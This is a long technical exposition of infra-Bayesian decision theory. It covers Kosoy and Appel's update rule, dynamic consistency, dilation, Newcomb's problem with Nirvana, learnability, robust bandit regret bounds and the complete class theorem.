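Naive updating can overturn a plan because the worst environment for the whole plan can differ from the worst environment for the part that remains. COPY is the worst case for always saying "tails", but it gives 1 when the coin lands tails, so the plan's value is still 0.5. REVERSE HEADS, the worst case for saying "heads" after heads, gives only 0.5 when the coin lands tails. The naive updater drops the tails branch, so it ignores this difference between the two environments.

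### The update rule

Let E be the event that the agent observes, and let g be the payoff function that describes how its plan would have done outside E. The infra-Bayesian update treats each a-measure (m, b) as follows, where m is the scaled distribution λμ:

1. Restrict m to E, without scaling it back up.
2. Add to b the expected payoff outside E, which is the integral of g over that region under m.
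3. Renormalise the whole set, as in the last section.

In the coin game, a state consists of an environment and a side of the coin. The agent would have said "tails" after tails, which pays 1 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS. After the coin lands heads, COPY therefore keeps a measure of 0.5 on heads and gets a constant of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. REVERSE HEADS also keeps a measure of 0.5, but its constant is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An answer that pays x in COPY and y in REVERSE HEADS then has a value of

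min(0.5x + 0.5, 0.5y + 0.25).

Saying "tails" (x = 0, y = 1) is worth 0.5 and saying "heads" (x = 1, y = 0) is worth 0.25, the same as before the toss.

Renormalising doesn't affect the choice. An answer that scored 0 in both environments would be worth 0.25, and one that scored 1 in both would be worth 0.75. Subtracting 0.25 from an answer's value and dividing by 0.5, the difference between these two values, gives min(x + 0.5, y), under which "tails" is worth 0.5 and "heads" is worth 0. The agent started with a credal set, but its updated belief is no longer crisp, because COPY has a constant of 0.5 and REVERSE HEADS has a constant of 0.

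The rule is shorter in terms of the function h. Write h[f, g] for the value of the payoff function that equals f on E and g elsewhere. The updated value of f is

(h[f, g] − h[0, g]) / S, where S = h[1, g] − h[0, g].

S takes the place of the probability of E, but it measures how much the plan's value depends on what happens in E. It is the plan's value if everything goes as well as possible in E, minus its value if everything goes as badly as possible there. For a credal set, S is the lowest probability of E under any distribution in the set if g is 0, and the highest if g is 1. If S is zero, renormalising fails.

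Payoff functions have to be continuous in this theory, but a payoff that equals f inside an event and g outside it can be discontinuous at the event's boundary. This doesn't happen when the event is a finite history of actions and observations, because two infinite histories that differ early on are never close together. For noisy observations, Kosoy and Appel replace the event with a continuous function L that gives the probability of the observation in each state. The combined payoff in each state is then L·f + (1 − L)·g.

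### Dynamic consistency and Bayes' theorem

Rearranging the formula for the updated value gives

h[f, g] = h[0, g] + S × (updated value of f).

The left side is the value before the observation of a plan that yields f in E and g elsewhere. For a fixed g, the terms h[0, g] and S don't depend on f. So if S is positive, one continuation of the plan has a higher updated value than another exactly when it gives the whole plan a higher value before the observation. This is the dynamic consistency theorem. In the coin game, the equation gives 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 for "tails" and 0.25 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25 for "heads".

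The theorem covers every pair of continuations, including ones the agent never intended to follow. It also covers agents with bad plans. If the agent was going to say "heads" after tails, the updated belief after heads ranks highest the continuation that works best in combination with that mistake. Observations can arrive in any order, since updating on E and then on a second event F, with the same g, gives the same result as updating once on both.

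Bayes' theorem has an analogue for an agent whose prior gives probabilities ζ₁, ζ₂, … to several infradistributions h₁, h₂, …. The agent's value for any payoff function is the average of their values, weighted by these probabilities. Substituting this average into the update formula shows that the updated value of f is the average of the updated values under each hypothesis, with weights proportional to ζᵢSᵢ. Sᵢ is the stake under hypothesis i and takes the place of the likelihood in the classical theorem.

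For example, suppose the agent gives probability one half to the coin game as described, with its Knightian uncertainty, and one half to a hypothesis on which the environment is certainly COPY and the coin lands heads 90% of the time. The agent still plans to say "tails" after tails. When the coin lands heads, the stakes are 0.5 and 0.9, so the new weights are 5/14 and 9/14. Saying "heads" is worth 0 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, or about 0.64 overall. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0, or about 0.18 overall. The agent now says "heads", as it would have planned to do before the toss (0.625 against 0.3).

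A hypothesis with a stake of zero gets no weight after the update, so if the agent would lose everything under a hypothesis no matter what it did, that hypothesis still has no effect on its choice.

Both theorems reduce to the classical ones when each belief has a single minimal point, which is then a probability distribution μ. Then h[f, g] is the sum of a part from E and a part from outside E. The outside part cancels in h[f, g] − h[0, g], leaving the integral of f over E. The stake S is μ(E), so the updated value is the ordinary conditional expectation and the weights in Bayes' theorem are ζᵢμᵢ(E). A classical Bayesian can ignore g because it adds the same amount to every option.

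### What the update depends on

For a general infradistribution, g doesn't cancel, and the update depends on the agent's utility function and on what it would have done had it observed something else. In the coin game, suppose the agent was going to say "heads" after tails. The constants are then 0 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. After the coin lands heads, saying "heads" is worth 0.25 and saying "tails" is worth 0, the opposite of the earlier order, so the agent's answer after heads depends on what it would have said after tails.

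The payoffs outside E matter even when they are the same under every hypothesis. Suppose one distribution in the set gave the agent's observation a probability of 0.2 and another gave it 0.8. The agent now chooses between bet A, with expected payoffs of 0.6 under the first distribution and 0.3 under the second, and bet B, with 0.3 and 0.6. If the agent would have got nothing without the observation, then before renormalising A is worth min(0.12, 0.24) = 0.12 and B is worth min(0.06, 0.48) = 0.06, so the agent picks A. If it would have got 1, the constants are 0.8 and 0.2, so A is worth min(0.92, 0.44) = 0.44 and B is worth min(0.86, 0.68) = 0.68, and the agent picks B. A classical Bayesian who started with equal weights on the two distributions would pick B in both cases.

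The worst case for the whole plan is the distribution that made the observation rare if the agent would otherwise have received a payoff of 0, and the distribution that made it common if the agent would otherwise have received 1. So two agents can start with the same credal set, see the same thing and end up with different beliefs because they want different things. In classical theory, one can describe an agent's beliefs without knowing what it wants, but in infra-Bayesianism this is true only of the initial belief.

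An agent can limit this drawback by keeping its initial h and a record of its observations. Because h doesn't involve any particular utility function, the agent can then compute an update for any goal. Two agents with different goals can also share their initial beliefs and observations, but they can't usefully exchange updated sets.

The agent's need to know what it would have done on other branches is harder to avoid. An agent that has already worked out its entire best policy knows this, but it can just follow the policy without updating. An agent that works out its choices as it goes would benefit from an update rule, but may have only a rough idea of what it would have done on other branches. Kosoy and Appel treat full knowledge of the policy as an ideal that real agents don't meet. Kosoy suspects, but has not published a proof, that a rule that forgets everything except the current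 state would lose little in some environments where the agent can always get from any state to any other.

### How economists handle the same problem

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler studied this problem in 1993. They considered rules that rank options after an event by filling in a fixed option on the branches that did not happen. The infra-Bayesian rule does this with the agent's own plan as the fixed option. Kosoy and Appel added a kind of belief that keeps the same form after an update, so the agent can update again and mix hypotheses.

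In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead kept the naive rule and required the initial set of distributions to be what they call rectangular. If a rectangular set contains two distributions, it also contains every distribution that combines one's probabilities for the observations with the other's conditional probabilities after each observation. Naive updating of such a set never overturns a plan, and the updated belief doesn't depend on the agent's utility function.

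Making the set in the coin game rectangular requires adding an environment that behaves like COPY after heads and like REVERSE HEADS after tails, and another that does the opposite. The worst case for always saying "tails" is then 0 after heads and 0.5 after tails, or 0.25 overall. Switching to "heads" after heads is also worth 0.25. Because the two plans tie from the start, the agent has no preference for naive updating to overturn. But the agent has given up its knowledge that a single environment governs both branches, so it loses the guarantee of 0.5. Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which the agent learns things. Epstein and Schneider's approach suits an agent that thinks the environment could differ from branch to branch.

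Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff (2007) keep the initial set and update only some of its members, chosen so that the plan the agent judged best remains best. In the version of the coin game where REVERSE HEADS pays 0.1 for saying "heads" after heads, the agent's credal set contains every mixture of the two environments. After heads, the agent could discard the mixtures that give COPY a probability above 0.8. Saying "tails" is then worth at least 0.2 and saying "heads" at least 0.1, so the agent still says "tails", as planned.

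The result is an ordinary set of distributions, which is simpler than a set of a-measures. But which distributions to keep depends on the plan and the available options, so this method also mixes belief with value. The method requires only that the best plan remain best, whereas the infra-Bayesian update preserves the ranking of all continuations.

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that agents of this general kind behave in ways most economists would call irrational, such as avoiding information. In the changed coin game, a naive updater that foresees its own switch to "heads" is guaranteed only 0.3 if it sees the coin. If it plays without looking and says "tails", it gets 0.5, so it would give up as much as 0.2 to avoid looking. An infra-Bayesian agent has no such reason to avoid looking, because it can still follow any plan that was available without looking, and it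 will keep to the plan it chose. Free information therefore can't lower its worst-case value, as long as looking doesn't change anything else.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object that agents who restore consistency by looking back at the plan are sensitive to irrelevant sunk costs. If its initial belief is crisp, the infra-Bayesian agent isn't sensitive to sunk costs in the ordinary sense. A fee paid before the toss lowers the payoff on every branch by the same amount, so it doesn't change how the agent ranks its options. The agent's choice does depend on the reward it would have received on another branch, which can make up for a low reward on this one in the same environment.

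A critic can answer that the coin has landed heads, so the agent will never get the reward for tails. The dynamic consistency theorem shows that an agent that ignores the other branch will sometimes depart from the plan with the best guarantee. This doesn't refute the critic, because someone who thinks that only the possibilities still open matter may accept that departure.

The economists' remaining complaint is that a set of priors can hardly be called a belief, because there is no useful way to update it. The infra-Bayesian version of Bayes' theorem partly addresses this by giving a definite rule for reweighting hypotheses, but the resulting belief still can't be described separately from the agent's goals.

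### Dilation

An observation normally makes an agent's opinion more precise, but when a set of distributions represents the agent's beliefs, an observation can make its opinion less precise whatever the agent observes. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect, called dilation, in 1993.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and, independently, the coin from the last section, whose chance of heads, p, is between 1/3 and 2/3. The agent doesn't see either coin but learns whether they landed alike. Beforehand, the probability that the fair coin landed heads is 1/2. If the coins landed alike, the fair coin shows heads exactly when the other one does, so the probability becomes p. If they landed differently, it becomes 1 − p. In both cases, the agent goes from a precise 1/2 to a range from 1/3 to 2/3.

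This can cost a naive updater money. Suppose that after the news it will choose between a bet that pays 1 if the fair coin landed heads and a guaranteed 0.45. Before the news, it would plan to take the bet, which it values at 0.5. But after either piece of news, it values the bet at 1/3 and takes the 0.45 instead. Because it can foresee this switch, it would pay up to 0.05 not to hear the news.

An infra-Bayesian agent that plans to bet in both cases does better. When it learns that the coins landed alike, the constant includes the chance that they landed differently with the fair coin on heads, which is (1 − p)/2. The bet contributes p/2 on the branch where the coins match. The two add up to 1/2 for every p, because the constant rises by as much as the bet's contribution falls. Taking the 0.45 instead gives 0.225 + (1 − p)/2, which is about 0.39 in the worst case, when p is 2/3. So the agent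 bets as planned and has no reason to avoid learning whether the coins match.

Planning removes the loss but not the dilation. If the agent gets a fixed payment when the coins differ and has a choice only when they match, its constants are the same for every p. After learning that the coins match, it values the bet at 1/3 and takes the 0.45. This still agrees with its plan, because a bet that pays only if the coins match and the fair coin shows heads wins with probability p/2, which was imprecise from the beginning.

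The remedy also requires the agent to know in advance what it will be offered after each piece of news. If someone unexpectedly offers it the bet after it learns that the coins match, it has no plan for the offer and must assume what it would have had if the coins had differed. After renormalising, the bet is worth 2/3 if the agent assumes it would have had the same bet, and 1/3 if it assumes a fixed payment. The certain 0.45 is worth 0.45 under either assumption, so the agent takes the bet under the first and declines it under the second.

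## How does the agent choose a policy, and what is it guaranteed?

The coin game in the last section had two environments and four policies, so we could easily list what each policy would earn in each environment and pick the policy with the best worst case. An agent that keeps acting and observing has infinitely many policies, and the environment may respond to the policy itself, as when somebody predicts what the agent will do. The maximin rule still applies, but we need a more general description of the agent's beliefs to use it.

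### Belief functions

A history is a sequence of alternating actions and observations. An environment gives the probability of each observation, given the history so far and the agent's latest action. A policy and an environment together determine a probability distribution over histories. To represent the beliefs of an agent that doesn't know its environment, Kosoy and Appel use a belief function instead of a set of environments. A belief function assigns to each policy a set of a-measures over the histories that the policy can produce.

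They do this because different sets of environments can be indistinguishable under every policy. Suppose the agent presses either a left or a right button, once, and then sees whether a light is on. The first set contains one environment where the light is on and another where it is off, whichever button the agent presses. The second set contains one environment where only the left button turns on the light and another where only the right button does. The two sets have no environment in common, but under both, pressing either button may be followed by light or darkness, with no probability attached to either outcome. Every policy therefore has the same value under both sets, whatever the agent wants, so both sets give the same belief function.

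This works because the theory uses only deterministic policies. If the agent wanted the light on and could choose its button by flipping a coin the environment can't see, its worst-case chance of success would be 0 with the first set and 1/2 with the second.

When a belief function does come from a set of environments, the largest such set contains every environment whose outcomes the belief function allows under every policy. In the button example, this set consists of all four environments and their mixtures.

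Kosoy and Appel normalise a belief function as a whole. The lowest value that any policy gives to a payoff of 0 must be 0, and the highest value that any policy gives to a payoff of 1 must be 1. Normalising each policy's set separately would rescale policies by different amounts, which could change their ranking and break dynamic consistency.

### The best policy

The worst-case expected value of policy π, written V(π), is the lowest value that any a-measure in π's set gives to the agent's utility function. Under the maximin rule, the agent picks a policy with the highest V(π).

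With infinitely many policies, there might not be a highest value. Suppose a predictor foresees whether and when the agent will first press a button. It pays the agent 1 − 1/n today if the agent will first press on day n, and nothing if the agent will never press. Each extra day of waiting raises the payment, but waiting forever brings nothing, so every policy is worse than some other one.

A continuity condition in the definition of a hypothesis excludes cases like this. If two policies differ only after a very long time, their sets of a-measures must be almost the same. The condition allows a predictor that fills a box today if it foresees that the agent will behave well in each of the next 100 rounds, but not one that requires good behavior in every round forever. If the utility function is also continuous, V is continuous on a compact space of policies, so a best policy exists.

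An agent with several imprecise hypotheses can give them prior probabilities ζ₁, ζ₂, … and mix them, as with the two mints. The value of a policy is then the average of its worst-case values:

V(π) = ζ₁V₁(π) + ζ₂V₂(π) + …

Later observations shift these weights through the update rule, but they don't turn the Knightian uncertainty inside a hypothesis into probabilities.

A mixture of normalised belief functions isn't always normalised, because each function may reach its highest value under a different policy. Renormalising shifts and rescales the values of all policies in the same way, so it doesn't affect which policy the agent chooses.

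### Newcomb's problem and Nirvana

Newcomb's problem is a standard test for theories of choice. An agent faces two boxes, one transparent and one opaque, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the transparent box contains $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if a very accurate predictor predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

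Suppose the agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the opaque box is full. If it takes only that box, it gets $1 million or nothing. If it takes both, it gets $1,001,000 or $1,000. The worst cases are $0 and $1,000, so an agent following the maximin rule takes both. But this description leaves out the predictor's accuracy, and agents who take both boxes usually end up with $1,000.

Kosoy and Appel put the prediction back in by adding an imaginary observation called Nirvana, which ends the history and counts as infinite reward. Each environment has one prediction built in. If the agent acts as predicted, it gets the contents of the boxes it takes; otherwise it goes to Nirvana. With a perfect predictor, the payoffs are as follows.

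| The agent takes | Prediction: opaque box only | Prediction: both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An environment with a wrong prediction gives the agent infinite reward, so it is never the worst case. The worst case for each choice therefore has the correct prediction, and the agent takes only the opaque box. The agent never expects to reach Nirvana, because the theory requires the belief function to allow some outcome without Nirvana for every policy. Without this requirement, the agent would ignore everything else in pursuit of an infinite reward that doesn't exist.

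Now suppose the predictor fills the opaque box wrongly 1% of the time. Each environment still has the agent's policy built in, but now gives the wrong contents with probability 0.01. Taking only the opaque box then has an expected value of $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of $11,000. The agent takes only the opaque box as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

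Nirvana could instead count as the highest ordinary reward in every later round, which simplifies the mathematics. But a finite bonus doesn't always rule out wrong predictions. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent has only a 1% chance of exposing a wrong prediction, reaching Nirvana adds at most 0.01 to its expected value. A wrong prediction that lowers the agent's expected value by 0.5 would still be the worst case.

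In some environments, what happens can depend on the agent's policy as well as on its actions. A general theorem lets one build a belief function from any set of such environments, provided the continuity condition holds uniformly across the set. The maximin policies for that belief function are exactly those with the highest worst-case expected utility over the set. If the set has only one member, the agent chooses as updateless decision theory recommends, following the policy with the highest expected utility as judged from the start, including any effect of the policy itself.

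The theorem shows that infra-Bayesian beliefs can represent Newcomb's problem and that the maximin rule then gives the updateless answer. It assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis, so it doesn't show that an agent with a broad prior would learn from experience that someone is predicting it.

The theory can do without Nirvana, which may look like an ad hoc trick. One can remove every a-measure that gives Nirvana a positive probability, because those a-measures are never the worst case. If two hypotheses give each policy the same value under every utility function, they are identical after this removal. In later work, Kosoy and Appel start from a description of the whole world that has no separate place for the agent's actions, and bring in the policy by updating on the fact that the agent follows it. A state of maximum utility that plays the role of Nirvana then appears without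 being added by hand.

### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses

A causal hypothesis comes from a set of environments that respond only to what the agent does, possibly by sending it to Nirvana. The coin game with COPY and REVERSE HEADS is an example.

Removing all outcomes that involve Nirvana from a causal hypothesis leaves a pseudocausal hypothesis. Newcomb's problem with an opaque box gives a pseudocausal hypothesis.

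An acausal hypothesis contains no Nirvana either, but it need not come from any set of ordinary environments. The transparent version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor is an example.

In the transparent version, the agent sees whether the main box is full before it chooses. The other box holds $1. The predictor puts $100 in the main box if the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. An agent that would do this, but would take both boxes if the main box were empty, should get $100. But suppose the environment has the prediction "takes both boxes in either case" built in. The main box is then empty, so the agent takes both and gets $1. It never sees the main box full, which is the only case where it would prove the prediction wrong. Nirvana doesn't rule this environment out, so the agent's worst case is $1, the same as for an agent that always takes both.

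The formal difference is that, in a pseudocausal hypothesis, if one policy allows a distribution over histories and another policy could have produced all the same histories, the other policy must allow that distribution too. An agent that always takes both boxes can find the main box empty and take both. The agent in the last paragraph would have done the same on seeing an empty box, so the condition would allow this outcome for it as well, even though a perfect predictor would have filled its box.

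The problem disappears if the predictor has a small chance of error. Suppose it is wrong 1% of the time. An agent with the wrong prediction built into its environment then sees a full box with probability 0.01, takes only that box, and goes to Nirvana. Because Nirvana's reward is infinite, the worst case is again an environment with the correct prediction. Taking one box when it is full is then worth $99.01, while always taking both is worth $2. For perfect predictors, Kosoy and Appel assign such a situation an infinitesimal probability, which is still enough to make an infinite reward count.

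Only some perfect predictors lead to an acausal hypothesis. The difficulty arises when an agent has to accept less in a good situation to make that situation possible, because a wrong prediction can then keep the agent out of it. It doesn't arise when the agent has to accept a loss in a bad situation to make that situation impossible, because a wrong prediction then puts the agent in that situation, where it can show that the prediction is wrong.

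### Learnability

The maximin rule guarantees an agent V(π) if its hypothesis is true, but the agent normally has many hypotheses and must find out which are true. A set of hypotheses is learnable if the agent can do this without losing much value.

Suppose the agent gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and its utility is a weighted average of these rewards in which the weight is multiplied by γ < 1 at each step. If γ is close to 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present, so rewards lost during a finite period of learning reduce utility only slightly. The regret of a policy under a hypothesis is the highest value any policy has under that hypothesis, minus the value of the policy itself. A class of hypotheses is learnable if there are policies, one for each γ, whose regret under every hypothesis in the class goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

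A hypothesis can describe a single property of the environment, so several hypotheses can be true at once. When a hypothesis is true, the agent's expected reward is at least its worst-case value under that hypothesis. So if a class of hypotheses is learnable, an agent that learns it earns, in the long run, at least the value guaranteed by each true hypothesis in the class.

Suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit it guesses correctly in the string where every second bit is 0 and the agent cannot model the others. The property "every second bit is 0" guarantees an average of 1/2, since the agent can guess 0 for those bits and at worst gets all the others wrong. The Bayesian agent that came to believe in fair coin tosses had no reason to prefer one guess to another, and it would average only 1/4 if it always guessed 1.

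Some classes of hypotheses are not learnable. Suppose one of two doors leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 forever, the other leads to a room that gives a reward of 0 forever, and the agent cannot go back. No policy has low regret under both the hypothesis that the left door is the good one and the hypothesis that the right door is. The classical theory has the same limitation.

If a class of hypotheses is learnable, any policy that is best under a prior giving every hypothesis a positive probability will learn the class, so the agent doesn't need a specially designed learning policy. Average the regret over the hypotheses, weighted by the prior. The best policy under the prior has the lowest average regret, so its average is no higher than that of the policies that learn the class, and theirs goes to zero. Regret is never negative, so the best policy's regret under hypothesis i is at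 most its average regret divided by ζᵢ, the prior probability of that hypothesis. This bound also goes to zero, but learning may take a long time if ζᵢ is very small.

### How fast can the agent learn?

Learnability does not imply that an agent learns quickly. Researchers have proved regret bounds for tasks that repeat in rounds, beginning with bandit problems. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees the result.

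*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives each arm a fixed but unknown credal set of distributions over outcomes. In each round, the outcome may come from any distribution in the chosen arm's set, and the distribution may depend on everything that has happened so far. A hypothesis assigns a credal set to each arm, so it is a belief function for a single round, with arms in place of policies.

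In one of Kosoy's examples, a system sets a city's traffic lights each day. Residents drive to the beach or the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. The expected total number of leisure trips is constant but unknown, as is the expected traffic on the third road. The split between beach and cinema trips may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves, in ways nobody can model. A hypothesis specifies the two constants but not the split. In the worst case, all the leisure drivers take the route with the longer waits at red lights.

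The regret after T rounds compares the learner with an agent that knows the true hypothesis but not which distributions will come up. It is T times the best worst-case expected reward per round under that hypothesis, minus the learner's worst-case expected total reward.

This standard is weaker than the usual one for adversarial bandits, which compares the learner with the best fixed arm in hindsight. Suppose the only true hypothesis in the class is that arm A gives a reward of 0.5 and arm B gives at least 0.4. If B in fact gives 0.9 in every round, an agent that always picks A has no regret by Kosoy's standard, though it gets 0.4 less per round than it would by picking B. If the class also includes the true hypothesis that B gives at least 0.8, and the agent can learn the class, its average reward must eventually be at least 0.8.

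The learner needs to assume less because it is held to a weaker standard. Algorithms for adversarial bandits with infinitely many arms require the reward to depend on the arm in some regular way, such as linearly. Kosoy requires only the credal set to depend on the arm this way, so the reward itself may jump when a light's duration crosses some threshold. Existing adversarial algorithms work when there are only a few arms, so the new theory matters mainly when there are many.

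Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data and selects the one with the highest worst-case reward. It then plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome lets it narrow the set substantially. It is thus optimistic about which hypothesis is true but pessimistic within each one. If the selected hypothesis is right, the agent earns what it was promised. If it is too optimistic, the outcomes tend to rule it out. The regret is at most

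Õ(R d² w^(5/6) √T / s + d² C),

where Õ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Here d is the dimension of the space that describes the hypotheses, w is the dimension of the space of linear conditions that each hypothesis puts on the average outcome, and C is the range of the rewards. R measures how large the hypotheses are in a suitable norm. The number s is the sine of an angle, and it is small if a credal set only grazes the edge of the space of possible outcomes. A slight error in estimating such a set can change its worst case a great deal, just as a slight shift of a line that barely cuts a circle moves the crossing points a long way.

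Regret grows like √T, so the average regret per round shrinks like 1/√T, and 100 times as many rounds reduce it by a factor of about ten. Regret grows only logarithmically if the hypotheses have a positive gap. A positive gap means, roughly, that whenever an overoptimistic hypothesis recommends a bad arm, the average outcomes it predicts for that arm differ from the true ones by at least some fixed distance.

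The bound applies only to hypotheses expressed as equations for average outcomes. Kosoy found that simple bandits with inequalities on the expected reward, such as "this arm's expected reward is at least 0.4", often have poor regret bounds when the agent sees only its reward. This restriction matters because a guaranteed minimum is the most natural kind of partial knowledge.

### From bandits to tasks with several steps

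*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to any repeated decision with a known reward function, where each hypothesis assigns a convex set of outcome distributions to each action. An action can be a policy for a whole multi-step episode, so the framework covers reinforcement learning with a reset after each episode.

The algorithm estimates what each action will lead to, then randomises over actions so that it either earns close to what the plausible hypotheses guarantee or gains information that separates them. The fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient measures how much reward per round a learner may have to give up when it can't distinguish hypotheses that differ by about ε. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, and the total estimation error grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, regret grows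 no faster than Tᵖ for some p below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm can achieve such a bound.

Estimation is harder than in the classical case. Suppose that under a true hypothesis an arm's reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is 0.8, and the learner keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, but the learner is too optimistic in every round. Appel and Kosoy solve this with a kind of prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions contradict it. Another, pessimistic bettor profits if the predicted reward is too high. The algorithm sets its predictions so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, so none of them can keep profiting and both kinds of error stay small.

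For the linear bandits in Kosoy's thesis, with finitely many outcomes, Appel and Kosoy prove a bound of

Õ(d R (1/s + 1) √(wT)).

It grows with d where the earlier bound grew with d², which matches the known rate for classical linear bandits.

They also apply the method to robust Markov decision processes. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. In a robust one, a state and an action determine only a set of distributions over the next state and reward. With H steps per episode, S states, A actions and T episodes, the regret is at most

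Õ(H √(S³AT)),

provided that, in at least one permitted environment, the expected total reward from any point in an episode is at most 1. The best earlier bound was Õ(H² S^(1/3) A^(1/3) T^(2/3)), and one of its factors of H came from not making that assumption. If we leave out that factor, constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower once T exceeds S⁷A. With ten states and four actions, that takes 40 million episodes, so the improvement is mainly about the very long run.

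The weaker standard, which measures regret against the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, has a strong justification here. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of robust decision processes in which every learner's regret against the best action in hindsight grows exponentially with episode length, while regret by the weaker standard stays polynomial.

### Computation

These results measure learning by the number of rounds and don't account for the computing time the learner needs between rounds. Appel and Kosoy say that their algorithm for robust decision processes is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T for these processes.

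*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time learner for one special case. The arms are points in one ball, the outcomes are points in another, possibly of a different dimension, and the reward is linear in both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome, with a lower limit on s. The learner's regret is at most Õ(√T), with a hidden factor polynomial in the dimensions, 1/s and the range of the reward. No learner can improve on the √T growth rate by more than logarithmic factors, because this setting includes the classical linear bandit, which already has regret of that order.

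The learner uses an ellipsoid to record the combinations of arm and average outcome that it has seen. It scores each arm by its lowest reward over all outcomes, after adding a penalty to outcomes that don't fit the ellipsoid so that they are less likely to be the worst case. It plays the arm with the highest score until the average outcome fits so badly that the ellipsoid has to grow, which happens only about log T times in T rounds. Each block of rounds played with the same arm adds about √T to the regret, plus about 1/√T per round, so the total regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak's first version used blocks of fixed length and had regret of order T^(2/3). They credit OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra with the improvement to √T.

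Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so it has no polynomial-time solution unless P = NP. One such change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a triangle. The probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes form a simplex, so by far the most common kind of problem is hard in general. The problem also becomes hard if the ball of arms is replaced with a general polytope, or if the equations depend on the arm in a more complicated way.

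In these cases, even an agent that knows the true hypothesis can't efficiently find the best arm. Fast planning isn't enough either, because Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where planning is easy but learning is hard.

All three sets of results concern credal sets and tasks that restart each round or episode. They don't cover a-measures with constants, hypotheses with Nirvana, or a single run without resets, where early mistakes have lasting effects. The general definition of learnability includes all of these but doesn't give a rate.

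### A working agent

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles problems that have finitely many outcomes and are stateless, meaning that the agent's actions in one round don't change the situation it faces in the next.

An infradistribution usually contains infinitely many a-measures. The program stores only the corners of the set of minimal points, because these are enough to determine every worst-case value. The update is linear before renormalising, so it creates no new corners, and the program only updates the ones it has. The agent can mix beliefs by probability or unite them under Knightian uncertainty, and it can nest the two operations. If each hypothesis has a single minimal point and the agent mixes hypotheses only by probability, it behaves like an ordinary Bayesian.

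Aryal and colleagues compared the agent with classical reinforcement learning agents, including a Bayesian one, in an environment with Knightian uncertainty. They report that the infra-Bayesian agent had lower worst-case regret. In Newcomb's problem, it found the optimal strategy of taking only the opaque box and did better than agents based on classical decision theories.

Newcomb's problem is hard for a common type of learning agent, one that estimates the value of each action from experience. Suppose such an agent has settled on taking only the opaque box. The box is then nearly always full, so when the agent tries taking both, it usually gets an extra $1,000. It learns that taking both is better and switches, after which the predictor leaves the box empty. As Aryal and colleagues recount, Bell and others proved in 2021 that agents of this type can settle only on policies that still look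 best once the environment has adapted to them, which rules out taking only the opaque box.

A stateless test can show that the definitions are precise enough to program and that the program makes the choices the theory predicts. The worst-case comparison is weaker evidence of the theory's merits, because an agent that maximises its worst-case value should do better in the worst case than one that maximises an average, as long as its set of hypotheses includes what actually happens. A more informative test would use an environment that none of the agent's hypotheses describes completely, and would also report how much value the agent loses in ordinary cases.

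The test also avoids the hardest parts of the theory. Its task has no state, so it has no traps, and the agent never has to weigh a long plan against what it would have done on other branches. The number of corners may also become a problem in larger tasks. Mixing hypotheses by probability combines each corner of one with each corner of the others, so ten hypotheses with two corners each can produce up to 1,024 combinations for the program to check.

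## What does the infra-Bayesian complete class theorem establish?

A complete class theorem derives a belief from an agent's choice of policy, the reverse of the last section, where the belief determined the policy. Diffractor and Vanessa announced a version for infra-Bayesian beliefs at the start of their 2020 posts, and ended up proving that every undominated policy is the best one under some infradistribution. They also conjectured that an infradistribution can reproduce an agent's whole ranking of its policies if the ranking satisfies a convexity condition. They couldn't prove this, but it is true for the finite problems they considered, and the proof needs little more than the separating hyperplanes behind Wald's theorem.

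### One policy

As in the finite case of Wald's theorem, Kosoy and Appel assume finitely many states, observations and actions. The agent makes one observation, takes one action and receives a payoff between 0 and 1. Its policy cannot randomise. Policies with the same payoff vector count as the same policy.

The theorem establishes that if no other policy dominates a policy π, some infradistribution over the states gives π a strictly higher value than it gives any policy with a different payoff vector.

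To prove it, write v(s) for the payoff of π in state s, and define

h(f) = the minimum over all states s of f(s) − v(s).

For π itself, h is zero. Any other policy must do worse than π in at least one state, or it would dominate π, so its h is negative. Therefore π has the highest value.

The remaining step is to turn h into an infradistribution. The function h is monotone, concave and Lipschitz because it is the minimum of finitely many linear functions with positive slopes. If M is π's highest payoff in any state, then h(0) = −M and h(1) = 1 − M, so adding M normalises h. The duality theorem then implies that h + M is an infradistribution. For each state s, it contains one a-measure, which assigns s probability 1 and has scale 1 and constant M − v(s).

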